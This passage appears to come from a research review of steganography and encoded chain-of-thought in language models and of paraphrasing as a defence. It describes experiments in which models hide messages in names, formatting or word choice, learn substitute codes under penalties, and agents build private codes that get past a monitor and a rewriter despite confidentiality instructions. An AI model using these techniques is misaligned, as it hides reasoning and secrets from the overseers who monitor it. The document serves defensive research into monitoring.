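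Roger and Greenblatt scored answers by how often GPT-4 preferred them to reference answers. Paraphrasing lowered this score by 8% on open-ended questions, but by very little on mathematics problems. The loss on open-ended questions also affected answers that contained no hidden message. A weaker model can restate the few insights that a mathematics answer depends on, whereas GPT-4's preference between open-ended answers often depends partly on style.

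In October 2023, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 added about 5% to the price. The delay was a bigger problem because GPT-3.5 was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so a user who had to wait for both waited about 50% longer.

Roger and Greenblatt tried to make their test hard for the paraphraser. Their senders could use elaborate programs and agree on secret settings with the receiver in advance, which a model in ordinary use might not be able to do. But they note that models trained for a long time may find irregularities in language that no human designer would think of. They used only two sets of questions, and they expected computer code and scientific papers to be harder to paraphrase.

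### Why invented names got through

The acronym scheme is crude, but it exploits the requirement that a paraphrase keep the facts. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's examples, the user asked for a story that combined two short passages, and the model set it in a small town called NNOLMH. The paraphraser, GPT-3.5, rewrote nearly every sentence but kept the town's name. A fictional town can have any name, so there was no reason to change this one.

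In another example, the user asked for a password of at least ten characters. The model suggested "6JUSHQ", which is too short and contains the hidden string, and the paraphraser copied it unchanged. In one sense this was correct, because changing a password would usually be a mistake. Showing the paraphraser the user's question would not help here, since the password is the answer.

The suspicion check described in the previous section catches the most blatant of these names, so Roger and Greenblatt also tested a sender that could run the same check on its own answers. The sender replaced any answer that looked suspicious with an ordinary one that carried no message. With this precaution, the acronym scheme still got an average of 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspicion and only a small loss of quality.

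The check reduced the scheme's capacity, because the sender had to give up on many of its messages, but some hidden information could still get through. Roger and Greenblatt's conclusion that senders would find it very difficult to exceed 3 bits per kilobyte assumes both a paraphraser that is given the question and a penalty for abnormal answers. Without the penalty, a paraphraser that leaves unfamiliar names unchanged can let much more through.

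A fixed rule could help with some of these cases. A program could replace every fictional place name with one from a standard list, which would remove the message without spoiling the story. A password has to be unpredictable, so it cannot come from a standard list, but a separate program could generate it instead of the model. Both remedies take an arbitrary choice away from the sender, and both require somebody to notice that choice in advance.

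### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Roger and Greenblatt measured whole messages, so their results do not show which features of a text a paraphraser changes. Anwar and colleagues tested this with six one-bit codes, each hidden in a single feature of the text. A model read a loan application and wrote a summary that did not mention the applicant's nationality. A receiver then had to predict the loan decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that every English applicant got a loan and no Welsh applicant did, so a receiver who could recover the nationality would always be right.

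For each code, the researchers first told a Qwen model the rule and had it write at least 2,000 summaries that followed it. They then removed the rule from the instructions and trained a copy of the model on these examples to write and read summaries in the code. Writing and reading happened in separate runs, so only the summary passed between them. Before paraphrasing, the model reading the summaries decoded the hidden message correctly every time with all six codes.

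The untrained Qwen model also paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each code. Its mild instructions came from a prompt Anthropic had designed for mathematical reasoning, and told it to keep every detail, the exact structure and roughly the original length. The aggressive instructions said that the text might contain a hidden message and listed possible hiding places, including capital letters, punctuation, synonyms and sentence lengths. They told the model to change all of these while preserving the meaning.

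| Code | The sender's two options | Receiver right after mild paraphrase | Receiver right after aggressive paraphrase | Samples with content damaged by aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading case | Capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| List format | Numbers or dashes | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| Word pair | "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Voice | Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 16% |
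| Added concerns | Neutral summary, or sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Slant on facts | Favourable or unfavourable reading of education and work | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The mild paraphraser removed only the voice code. It had no instruction about capital letters, so it predictably left the headings unchanged. The list code survived even though the mild instructions asked for numbered lists and prohibited bullet points. A paraphraser that followed these instructions would have turned every dashed list into a numbered one, and the receiver could only have guessed. The mild paraphraser converted one of the two dashed examples that Anwar and colleagues print. If half the applicants were Welsh and such conversions caused all the errors, an accuracy of 96% means that it converted only about 8% of the dashed lists. The instruction to keep the exact structure of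 the text may have overridden the one about numbering.

The aggressive paraphraser did much better on the four surface codes, but it too was inconsistent. Its instructions listed unusual capitalisation as a possible hiding place and called for conventional formatting, yet one of the printed summaries was entirely in lower case. Another began with a properly capitalised heading but returned to lower case before the end.

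Neither paraphraser had much effect on the two codes that put the signal in the summary's meaning, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the signal.

### What the accuracy figures leave open

The accuracies of 74% and 61% may have little to do with the codes, since the applicants' finances alone predict about 70% of the decisions. Anwar and colleagues trained a separate model on ordinary summaries with no code in them, which was right 68% of the time. A receiver that had completely lost the code could in principle do about as well from the financial figures alone.

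The receivers do not seem to have done this, however. When the mild paraphraser destroyed the voice code, the receiver's accuracy fell to 50%, well below what the finances alone would have allowed. The receiver had apparently learned to use only the grammar. If the receivers for headings and lists behaved the same way, most of their remaining accuracy came from traces of the code.

A comparison with the separate model is inconclusive. After aggressive paraphrasing, the receiver's accuracy gain was 8 points larger than this model's on summaries with the list code and 13 points larger on those with the heading code. The heading result may be misleading, because the separate model did unusually badly on those summaries, which were longer and more analytical than the ones it had trained on. When the researchers let it first restate the original summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from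 48% to 65%. A similar improvement after paraphrasing would have removed the 13-point difference.

The word-pair receiver's 38% accuracy is below chance, which means that some of the signal survived in reverse, as the previous section explained. This probably happened because a paraphraser told to choose its own words avoids the ones in the original. "Employment" then often becomes "job", and "job" becomes something else. In one printed example, the paraphrase of a summary that used "employment" throughout referred to the applicant's "present job". Reading the applicant's finances can't explain the result, because it would have raised the receiver's accuracy.

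A channel may still carry information even when a receiver's accuracy is exactly 50%. Anwar and colleagues trained their receivers only on the original summaries. When a paraphraser turns a passive sentence into an active one, it may leave a slightly unusual word order, which a receiver trained on such sentences might recognise. The figures in the table therefore describe receivers that had not trained on paraphrased text.

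The sender in this test was also weaker than it could have been, because each code used one feature instead of repeating the message in another. However, the researchers taught the codes with clean examples, and they note that codes models develop in training may be noisier and easier to disrupt. They present the test as evidence that paraphrasing can fail, without claiming that it always will.

### What the aggressive paraphraser damaged

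To check whether the paraphrases preserved the content, Anwar and colleagues used the Qwen model to compare 100 summaries per code with their paraphrases. It flagged damage in about 3% of the mild paraphrases and 16% of the aggressive ones. The word-pair code had the largest fall in accuracy and the most damage, at 24%. The aggressive paraphraser also changed the wording of that code's summaries the most.

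The printed examples contain several other errors besides the rounded figures and the annual expenses relabelled as monthly. Twelve years in a position became "a decade and a half", and nine years became a decade. "Full-time" became "permanent", which describes the length of a contract, not the hours. In one summary, a statement that costs exceeded earnings replaced the applicant's income of $50,671 and expenses of $71,190. In another, the section on employment history broke off after a few words.

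Some of the changes that the researchers marked would not matter to a human reader. For instance, they marked amounts that the paraphraser wrote out in words, but "forty-two thousand six hundred sixty-eight dollars" is still the right amount. A program that looks for digits might miss it, so the harm depends on who or what reads the text next. The 16% figure is rough because a model did the judging.

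In a second test, Anwar and colleagues measured how paraphrasing affected decisions. They took 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to the model that had learned to judge ordinary summaries. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered its overall accuracy only slightly, from 69% to 66%, but this average hid most of a bias towards weak applicants. Accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications that should succeed and fell from 67% to 59% on those that should fail. Vague wording had removed some of the warning signs, such as high expenses, which made weak applicants look stronger.

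### Fixed rules for known features

For three of the four surface codes, a short program would have done better than either paraphraser by writing every heading in the same case, starting every list item with a number, and replacing "job" with "employment". Anwar and colleagues did not test such a program, but the result follows from how the codes work. If every heading is put in lower case, the receiver gets lower-case headings whichever option the sender chose, so no training can help it recover the message. The program would also leave the dollar amounts and years of service unchanged.

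A defender can also check whether a rule worked. For example, a program can quickly test whether a text is already in NFC, and applying NFC again changes nothing. No comparable test can confirm that a paraphraser has changed every feature it should have. Against the list code, the mild paraphraser had the right instruction but mostly did not follow it.

If a defender uses both paraphrasing and normalisation rules, the rules should run last, because a paraphraser may copy unusual characters or list formatting from the original text and may add variations of its own. Joining two pieces of normalised text can create a sequence that is no longer in standard form, so a program that normalises a long document in parts has to check where the parts meet.

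The voice code is harder to handle with rules. To change a passive sentence into an active one, the program must work out who performed the action, and some sentences omit this. Both paraphrasers reduced the receiver's accuracy on this code to about chance.

Word lists also become unreliable as they grow. "Employment" and "job" are interchangeable in most loan summaries, but "job title" should not become "employment title". "Big" and "large" are often synonyms, but a big sister is not a large sister. A list that is safe for one type of document can therefore introduce errors into another. It also misses pairs that nobody thought to include, whereas a paraphraser has some chance of changing those words.

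## Private codes that models learn

A list of forbidden words has another weakness when a developer uses it in training. The model still needs something that serves the same purpose as those words, so training rewards any substitute not on the list, and a code can develop without anyone designing it. Models can also develop a code without training, by exchanging messages and finding out which ones work.

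### Training against a list of words

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, trained small models on a reward with two main parts:

reward = score for a correct answer − penalty for forbidden strings in the chain of thought

The set-up imitates a situation in which a developer sees a model reasoning about something undesirable, such as cheating on a test, and penalises the reasoning. If the cheating still earns a high score, the model does best by continuing to cheat and describing it in different words.

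In one task the model had to multiply numbers such as 234 and 789, which it could do only by writing out intermediate steps. When the list of banned strings contained only the asterisk, the model wrote "times" instead. The researchers banned "times" and several other strings, and the model switched to a multiplication dot. They then asked another language model for synonyms and banned about 70 strings, and the first model used a rarer character that looks like an asterisk. A human reader would have understood all three substitutes, so the model had hidden its reasoning only from the program that checked for banned strings.

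The substitutes were less obvious in a task about coin flips. The model read which side a coin started on and whether each later flip matched the one before, and had to work out the final side. The banned list included "heads", "tails" and their shorter forms, down to the single letters H and T. The model learned to write R and L instead, and in other runs S and D or P and D. The letter R doesn't suggest heads, but a careful reader could work out its meaning by comparing the letters with the flips. In the main experiment, the model learned a working code within six hours in only one of three runs.

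Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model used the letters to calculate its answer or did the calculation inside the network. On 320 problems, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves, always using the same letter for the first flip. That letter is wrong in about half the problems, and an error at the first flip reverses everything after it. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they supplied the same opening words without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. The model therefore relied on the letters already written in its reasoning to calculate its answer.

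A model can also extend a code to words that never appeared in training. In another experiment, a somewhat larger model answered questions about what the characters in short stories knew, wanted and believed, and it lost reward for naming them. Its scores dipped when it almost stopped using names, then recovered as it learned to refer to the characters in other ways, such as by nicknames. In test stories, it also replaced names that had never appeared in training, so a defender who collected its substitutes during training would have had an incomplete list.

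A list of strings is a much cruder monitor than a language model that reads for meaning, and it makes this kind of substitution easy. Skaf and colleagues chose it partly because it makes the resulting codes easy to recognise. A more capable monitor would probably catch "times" and might catch R and L, but the same pressure would then favour substitutes that this monitor misses.

Training can also produce codes between separate models. Mathew, McCarthy and colleagues (2024), in *Steganography in Large Language Models*, report that optimisation pressure can indirectly lead models to collude through hidden messages. These messages could withstand both a monitor looking for them and a paraphraser. Dineen and colleagues, who cite the version published in 2025, say this can happen when the models optimise against paraphrasing. The result shows that such codes are possible, but not how often ordinary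 training would produce one or whether a code that gets past one paraphraser would get past another.

### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

The coin-flip model wrote in code but did not try to disguise it. A monitor would have more trouble with a model that hid a forbidden calculation inside an ordinary-looking answer. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that leading models could not get even a short hidden message past a monitor without extra help, such as private notes and a scheme agreed in advance. They could do simple reasoning in code but rarely managed to disguise it.

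Schulz and colleagues returned to this in September 2026 with newer models and compared three abilities. In the message test, the prompt supplied a series of values and the model had to hide them in its answer to an ordinary request. In the undisguised test, it had to calculate the values one after another and write them in a code with no cover text. In the disguised test, it had to calculate each value and hide it in an ordinary answer, mostly through formatting. A separate model rated how suspicious the answers looked.

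Schulz and colleagues first explained a scheme for hiding values in text to eight leading models and showed them worked examples. Several models could accurately hide values that were supplied to them, without looking suspicious. When they had to calculate the values as they went, they usually got the first few right and then did no better than chance. The researchers think the models worked out the first few steps internally and wrote down the results, but did not read the hidden values back to continue the calculation.

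Training by reward gave a similar result. A mid-sized Qwen model learned the undisguised code almost immediately and learned to hide values it was given in about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training on disguised reasoning, it recorded only 69% of the values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better when it could invent its own scheme.

A model that learns by reward has to produce the right behaviour by chance before training can reinforce it. The researchers therefore also trained models directly on examples of disguised reasoning. Six of the 11 combinations of model and task reached 95% accuracy, taking between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide a given message. At the upper end, one model needed 500 steps to learn to hide messages and 10,200 to learn disguised reasoning. The other five combinations had not reached 95% when the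 researchers stopped training.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult because, for each token, the model has to decode the last value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue a sensible answer to the visible question, all at once. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the one case in which models learned easily.

The visible task was to choose items for a bag with a weight limit. The model tries several combinations and keeps the best. It hardly matters which ones it tries, so it can use that choice to encode the hidden values. After seeing only examples, GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 values correctly, while the eight other models tested failed. It got the hidden problem right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. The mid-sized Qwen model learned a nine-step version in about twenty training steps. A larger Qwen model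 learned it even when its reward depended only on the final answer, though the prompt still described the scheme.

When the researchers changed one hidden value partway through, most of the successful models carried the error forward, and none returned to the right sequence except in the first few positions. This suggests that the models were using the hidden values in their calculations.

Paraphrasing is poorly suited to the bag task. A program with fixed rules could erase most of the formatting schemes, but the combinations that a model tries are part of its reasoning, so a paraphraser that has to keep every step will keep them. The mild paraphraser in Anwar and colleagues' loan-summary tests had instructions to preserve dead ends and useless steps, which would leave this channel intact. A rewriter that dropped the failed attempts would remove most of the channel, but anyone checking the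 reasoning would no longer see what the model had tried.

Schulz and colleagues find their results reassuring for people who monitor chains of thought, because models that learn to hide messages and to reason in code do not thereby learn to disguise their reasoning. But they also note that the records of working AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program. They had the resources to use their strongest training methods only on models less capable than the leading ones, and in each setting the more capable model was the one that succeeded at the bag task.

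### A rewriter trained to translate

If a model reasons in an undisguised code, a rewriter can help by translating it. In the coin-flip experiment from the previous section, an ordinary rewriter that Anwar and colleagues trained copied the code words, while a second one translated them. The code had two words for each side of the coin, which made it harder to read. An outside model gained only 8% as much from the reasoning as the model that knew the code, compared with 30% when the code had one word per side.

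Both rewriters were small models with 3 billion parameters. Each lost reward if the model that knew the code solved a problem using the original reasoning but got it wrong using the rewrite. The only difference in training was that the successful rewriter also earned reward for making the reasoning equally useful to the outside model.

That extra reward accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the normalised gap, the share of the reasoning's usefulness that only the insider can exploit. The gap was 0.93 before rewriting. The ordinary rewriter left it at 0.91, while the rewriter with the extra reward reduced it to 0.06. The prompt for these rewriters already warned that the text might contain code words and asked for plain language, so the instruction alone was not enough. Copying the text is a safe way to keep the insider's answers right, and the ordinary rewriter's reward gave it no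 incentive to do anything else.

In the printed sample, the successful rewriter's translation left out part of the reasoning. The original noted at each step whether the coin had landed on the same side as before, while the translation only listed heads and tails. The outside model could still find the answer, but a person checking the reasoning would have to go back to the problem to see why each step followed.

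The test also made translation fairly easy. The researchers chose only two meanings and four code words, and the rewriter could work out from the problem what the words had to mean. If it guessed wrongly, it would have earned less reward and could have corrected itself. To repeat the method elsewhere, a defender would need a set of tasks with known answers and access to a model that has learned the code and one that has not.

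Translating the code would be much harder if it referred to something outside the text. Anyone who has the coin-flip problem can check whether "Moon" means tails. But if two agents used the phrasing of a routine report to pass on a secret not stated in the report, a rewriter with access only to the report could not check its translation.

### A code without training

Dineen and colleagues studied such codes. In their simplest game, the sender saw one of four secret values, which it was instructed to keep confidential, and then chose one of four ready-made summaries of an inspection report. The summaries all said, in different words, that nothing was left to do. The receiver read the chosen summary and guessed the value, and both agents learned only whether the guess was right. Nobody gave them a codebook, and their underlying models did not change, but each agent kept a record of its own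 earlier rounds.

A code can develop from this without either model planning it. If the receiver reads a certain sentence and correctly guesses the second value, it has reason to make the same guess when that sentence reappears, and the sender has reason to reuse the sentence for that value. Dineen and colleagues calculate that if the sender always used the same sentence for each value, a receiver that merely ruled out its wrong guesses would average 71% accuracy after eight rounds and 99% after 24. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached 95% after 24 rounds, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

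Some pairs needed little or no practice. When the researchers asked separate copies of Sol to match four weather sentences to four values, both senders and receivers favored the same order, from clear skies to a thunderstorm. A new receiver read every message correctly before getting any feedback if the sender followed this order, and misread every one if the sender used a conflicting order. Feedback corrected the misreadings by the eighth round. Because the games openly allowed signalling, they show that copies of a model can share expectations, but not that the copies will use them against instructions.

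The main experiment was closer to ordinary work. A security company's agent knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this confidential. It wrote short updates for a customer's agent, which had to choose which connection to block. The updates were based on a public report that never changed. The two agents scored as a team whenever the customer's agent blocked the malicious connection, and after each round the security company's agent saw what the customer's agent had done. A monitor read every update alongside the public report and had instructions to block unsupported claims and anything that looked like disclosure or a code.

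After 60 rounds, pairs of Sol agents in ten separate games identified the malicious connection in 158 of 160 final checks, and the monitor approved every final update. In the first game, the update for one connection said the investigation team "remains assigned", while the update for another said the team "continues investigating". The receiver got all 16 final checks in that game right. When it was given the same messages without its record of earlier rounds, it got six of the 16 right.

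When the researchers replaced each final update with the same standard reply for every connection, accuracy fell to 27.5%, so the receiver was not relying on the public report or on patterns in the earlier answers. Accuracy was 26.2% when they kept the original updates but erased the receiver's history, so the updates did not openly reveal the answer. When they substituted updates that the sender had written for a different connection, the receiver followed the substitute in all 160 cases.

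Of Sol's 160 final updates, 42 claimed that someone was already reviewing or investigating the logs, which the public report did not support. In two others, the first letters of the opening words spelled the name of the connection. These cases do not explain the result, because Dineen and colleagues also analysed the games with Sol and a related model, Terra, as the sender after excluding such updates. In the remaining 228 updates, the receiver identified 220 connections when it had its history and 63 when it did not.

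Results varied widely when other models were the sender and Sol remained the receiver. Terra reached 96.2%, while Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, stayed near chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 built a channel in three of ten games, and the monitor rejected nearly all the final updates from Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers suggest that some models may have crossed a threshold of ability, although a sender may also fail because it follows the confidentiality instruction more closely or because its updates look more suspicious.

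### Rewriting an established code

The researchers also tested a rewriter, a separate Sol agent that saw only the public report and the sender's message. They first applied it to the final messages of the ten finished games. The receivers kept their histories, which described how the sender used to write, and had no chance to learn how the rewriter wrote. Their accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45% (72 of 160 checks).

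If the receiver's errors are spread evenly across the three wrong answers, the measurement section's capacity formula for longer messages gives about 1.9 bits per update before rewriting and 0.14 afterwards, out of a possible 2. Updates in the first game are about 110 characters long, so rewriting cut the channel's capacity from roughly 17 bits per kilobyte to just over 1, which is below Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte.

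Rewriting also changed facts. In 45 of the 160 rewrites, logs that the sender had described as available or awaiting review were described as under active review. A customer who believed this might not check them. Dineen and colleagues found only 28 cases in which the original stayed within the public report and the rewrite stated the same facts. Rewriting did not cause all of the other 132 failures, because some of the originals had already gone beyond the report.

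New wording seems to have been enough to disrupt the code, even when the rewriter did not damage the message. In the 28 cases where the rewrite was faithful, the receiver had got all of them right from the originals but got 12 right (43%) from the rewrites, about the same as the overall figure. The sample is small, though, and a language model helped to judge which rewrites were faithful.

### Rewriting from the first message

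Three new games used the rewriter from the first exchange. The sender had access to its own original wording, the receiver saw only the rewritten version, and neither was told about the rewriter. Each game was paired with a control game that had the same sequence of malicious connections but no rewriting. The table gives the number of correct answers in the 16 final checks.

| Game | No rewriting | Rewriting from the start | Rewriting from the start, then a standard reply | Rewriting from the start, receiver's history erased |
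|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

All three pairs learned a code that survived the rewriter, with final accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. They were behind the matching pairs trained without the rewriter after 20 rounds and never quite caught up, so the rewriter slowed learning and caused some lasting errors. But under the same assumptions as before, these accuracies correspond to about 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message. For messages of about 110 characters, that is roughly 7 to 11 bits per kilobyte, several times the rate when the same kind of rewriter was applied to a finished code.

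Feedback probably explains the difference. When rewriting makes two of the sender's phrasings look alike, the receiver confuses them and the team loses points, which pushes the sender towards other phrasings. Success reinforces phrasings that remain distinct. Over many rounds, this favours distinctions that survive rewriting, even though the sender never sees a rewritten message. The receiver learns from the rewritten text, so it has nothing to unlearn.

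Some of those distinctions may have been errors. The rewriter added claims of active review 74 times in these three games, and a false claim can carry a signal just as well as a true one if it appears more often with some originals than with others. Only ten of the 48 final checks used a faithful rewrite of an accurate update. The receiver got nine of these right, compared with six from the standard reply, but this subset is too small to show whether the code would have worked without the errors.

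Three games show that a rewriter can fail to prevent a code, but they are too few to estimate how often it will. Even within one game, 12 right out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 48% to 93%. That score is very unlikely to be luck, because a receiver that guessed would get 12 or more right less than once in 10,000 attempts. The rewriter was the same model as the two agents. A weaker or less similar model might have preserved fewer of the distinctions that Sol tends to make, or damaged more facts.

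Breaking an existing code is therefore a different task from preventing a new one. A test on finished messages measures only whether a rewriter breaks an existing code, because the receiver's code formed without the rewriter and the receiver has no chance to update it. If agents kept working together and receiving feedback after a defender turned on a rewriter, the receiver's accuracy might fall sharply and then recover. A test of such a system should keep the rewriter on throughout and run for as long as the agents will.

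A defender could also change the rewriter from time to time, so that the agents have to keep starting again. The pairs in these experiments needed tens of rounds to learn to communicate through a single rewriter, so frequent changes might not leave them enough time. This is a guess, and a signal that all the rewriters preserve would still get through.

### Memory and feedback

Rewriting changes the messages, but a code of this kind also depends on what the agents remember and what they find out afterwards. In the game with ready-made sentences, Sol pairs that kept their histories reached 94.7% accuracy. Erasing only the sender's history throughout lowered accuracy to 38.8%, and erasing only the receiver's lowered it to 24.7%, no better than guessing. Pairs still did better than guessing without the sender's history because the sender tended to pick the same sentence for one of the values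 anyway.

To test the role of feedback, Dineen and colleagues stopped 20 of these games after eight rounds, when accuracy was about 54%, and continued each both with and without further feedback. By round 24, accuracy was 87.5% with feedback and 58% without it. The difference between 54% and 58% is within the margin of error. In a separate set of games with Sonnet as the sender and Sol as the receiver, accuracy was 53% with true scores and 24% with false scores copied at random from earlier rounds.

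These results suggest two ways to defend against private codes without changing the text, which are to erase the receiver's history between messages and to keep the agents from learning whether each joint action succeeded. Both would make it harder for agents to cooperate on legitimate work, because the same history and feedback help them do it. Even if feedback is withheld, an agent may see the outcome for itself, for instance when it blocks a connection and an attack stops.

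Shortening the receiver's memory may not be enough. Once a code existed, Sol receivers that kept only the last eight of 60 rounds still got about 96% of the final checks right, and those that kept 16 did as well as those with the full record. Learning a code with so little memory could be harder than using one. Erasing all history would still leave codes that need none, such as the shared order of the weather sentences. In one successful Opus game, the initials of certain adjectives carried the answer, and a receiver with no history got 13 of 16 checks right.

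Messages can contain information even when the receiver fails to read the code. For each game with ready-made sentences, Dineen and colleagues used the final messages to work out which value each sentence stood for, then applied this key to messages from the fourth round. The key identified the values about 10 percentage points more often than the receivers had in that round. If an organisation stores its agents' messages, someone who later learns the code may therefore be able to recover secrets from early messages that the receiver could not yet read.

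## Paraphrasing as a test for hidden reasoning

Paraphrasing can also help show whether a model hides reasoning. If a model stores part of its reasoning in the exact wording of its chain of thought, replacing the wording should lower its accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the model is probably relying on the readable content. Unlike classical detection, this test requires no examples of reasoning without hidden content for comparison.

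Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They paraphrased the beginning of a model's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and found that accuracy hardly changed on almost all of their tasks. But their model predated the long reinforcement learning now used to train models to reason, which is when a private code seems most likely to develop.

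### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Fabien Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing as a defence in 2023. In 2025, at Anthropic, Roger used paraphrasing to test whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that can reason at length before it answers, hid reasoning in features such as the choice between numbered and bulleted lists.

Roger started with 10,000 chains of thought in which an early checkpoint of the model (a version saved partway through training) had solved a maths problem correctly. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased each one. Roger then took the base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through the reward training, and trained one copy on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Both copies then solved problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, writing all their own reasoning without a paraphraser.

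The experiment has to start from the base model because it should not have learned any code that the teacher developed during reward training. A student can then learn the code only from the transcripts. If the paraphraser has removed the code, a student trained on paraphrases should do worse than one trained on the original transcripts.

The two students' scores on a sample of 1,500 differed by about 1.4 percentage points, based on Roger's later estimate that five times the gap was about 7 points. Each score had a standard error of about 1 point. By comparison, accuracy was over 50 points higher with reasoning than without it. Students that learned to leave the reasoning blank, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did badly. The teacher's reasoning therefore helped because of what it contained, and not just because a longer text gives a model more room to compute.

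A high score for the student trained on paraphrases does not prove that the teacher never used a code. The teacher might have relied on one while discovering better methods, then written those methods out in readable form. The student could then learn the methods from the paraphrases without the code.

### Other versions of the experiment

Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. All scored much lower than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, but learning from paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference.

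He also cut the reasoning into pieces and had the paraphraser rewrite each piece separately, with slightly different instructions. Students trained on these paraphrases did slightly worse. A hidden code could explain this. A paraphraser that sees the whole text may change the style consistently, for example by turning every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into plain sentences. The student could then learn the same code in its new form. Rewriting the pieces separately is more likely to break the code.

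There are more ordinary explanations, though. The separate rewrites had a less consistent style, which probably made them harder to imitate. In the main experiment, Roger discarded pairs in which the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter than the original, which removed about 10% of the transcripts. He did not do this for the separate rewrites, so some of them may have lost content.

Roger also tried a cruder way to disrupt a fragile code, deleting words at random, with one of the weaker base models. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. He called the evidence ambiguous, because missing words also make ordinary reasoning harder to learn from. But the losses were about the same for originals and paraphrases. If only the originals had contained a fragile code, deleting words should have lowered accuracy more for them.

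### Paraphrasing while the model writes

Roger and Greenblatt's proposed defence paraphrases each paragraph as soon as the model writes it. Checking whether the model still gets the right answer tests the suspected model itself instead of a student. However, a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily indicate hidden reasoning, since a model can do worse simply because its own reasoning suddenly looks unfamiliar.

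In an exploratory run, Roger asked the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks but did not paraphrase them. Its accuracy on MATH fell by about 7 points, roughly five times the gap between the two students. A similar drop after paraphrasing would therefore be very weak evidence of hidden reasoning. The model may also start to imitate the paraphraser's style. The paraphraser would then soon be rewriting text close to its own, and small errors could build up with each round.

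One remedy is to compare a run that uses blocks and paraphrasing with a run that uses only blocks. This would account for the effect of dividing the text, but not for the effect of reading unfamiliar wording. Roger also suggested training the model on reasoning that is already partly paraphrased, so that it adapts to the interruptions. The model might then learn a version of the code that survives paraphrasing, much as Dineen and colleagues' agents did when a rewriter was present from the first message.

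### Results in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a repeat of Roger's experiment with 11,000 maths transcripts from the model's reward training. Claude Sonnet 4 did the paraphrasing, with new instructions that made it copy large chunks of text less often. The students then attempted each question in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 16 times. Anthropic found their performance "very similar" and concluded that people could probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths reasoning.

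The AIME consists of two 15-question papers a year, so the students faced no more than 30 different problems. A gap of a few points would be hard to detect with so few problems. The test was also expensive, and Anthropic ran it on a version of the model that had not finished training. The company expected similar results from the final version, because most of the reward training was already over and a code would probably emerge gradually.

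In April 2026 Anthropic reported the same test for Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 transcripts, the same paraphraser and an internal maths benchmark. The two students again performed very similarly. This time the company warned that a model that uses no hidden code may still leave out things a monitor needs to know.

Anwar and colleagues wrote in the same month that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have published evaluations meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic's later system cards give the question less prominence. The contents list of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, includes a section on how well a monitor can use the model's reasoning but none on encoded content. The contents list of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on encoded content either.

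A paraphrase test would have been useful for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But dense reasoning is harder to paraphrase. If the paraphraser misread the jargon, accuracy could fall even though the jargon was not a code.

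### Why either result can mislead

Anwar and colleagues argue that this kind of problem affects the test whatever the result. Accuracy depends on the paraphraser and on what the students learn, as well as on whether the teacher used a code.

| Situation | Do the students' scores differ? |
|---|---|
| The teacher used no code, and the paraphrases are faithful | No |
| The teacher used a code, and the paraphraser removed it | Yes, if the student trained on the originals learned the code |
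| The teacher used a code, and the paraphraser kept it | No, because both students can learn it |
| The teacher used a code that is too hard to learn from the transcripts | No, because neither student learns it |
| The teacher used no code, but the paraphraser dropped useful steps or wrote in a style that is hard to imitate | Yes |

Hidden codes can survive paraphrasing. In the loan-summary tests, a Qwen model given paraphrasing instructions adapted from Roger's removed only one of six planted codes. A stronger model might have followed the instructions more closely.

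Codes that are too hard to learn may be just as serious a problem. Schulz and colleagues often found disguised reasoning slow to teach, even when they trained models on examples of it. A teacher that has practised a code throughout its reward training could depend on it heavily, while a student that sees about 10,000 transcripts could learn only the readable part. The student trained on the original transcripts would then do no better than one trained on paraphrases.

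A paraphraser closely related to the teacher might also recognise a code and preserve it. Roger thought it very unlikely that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this with a code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but he agreed that other paraphrasers were worth trying. He had already tried a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but had great difficulty getting it to paraphrase long texts at all.

### How much the paraphrases changed

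Roger responded to the first of these worries by saying that his paraphrases visibly standardise the wording. He instructed the paraphraser to use a common format, and it chose its words with some randomness, so it did not always replace a given phrase with the same substitute.

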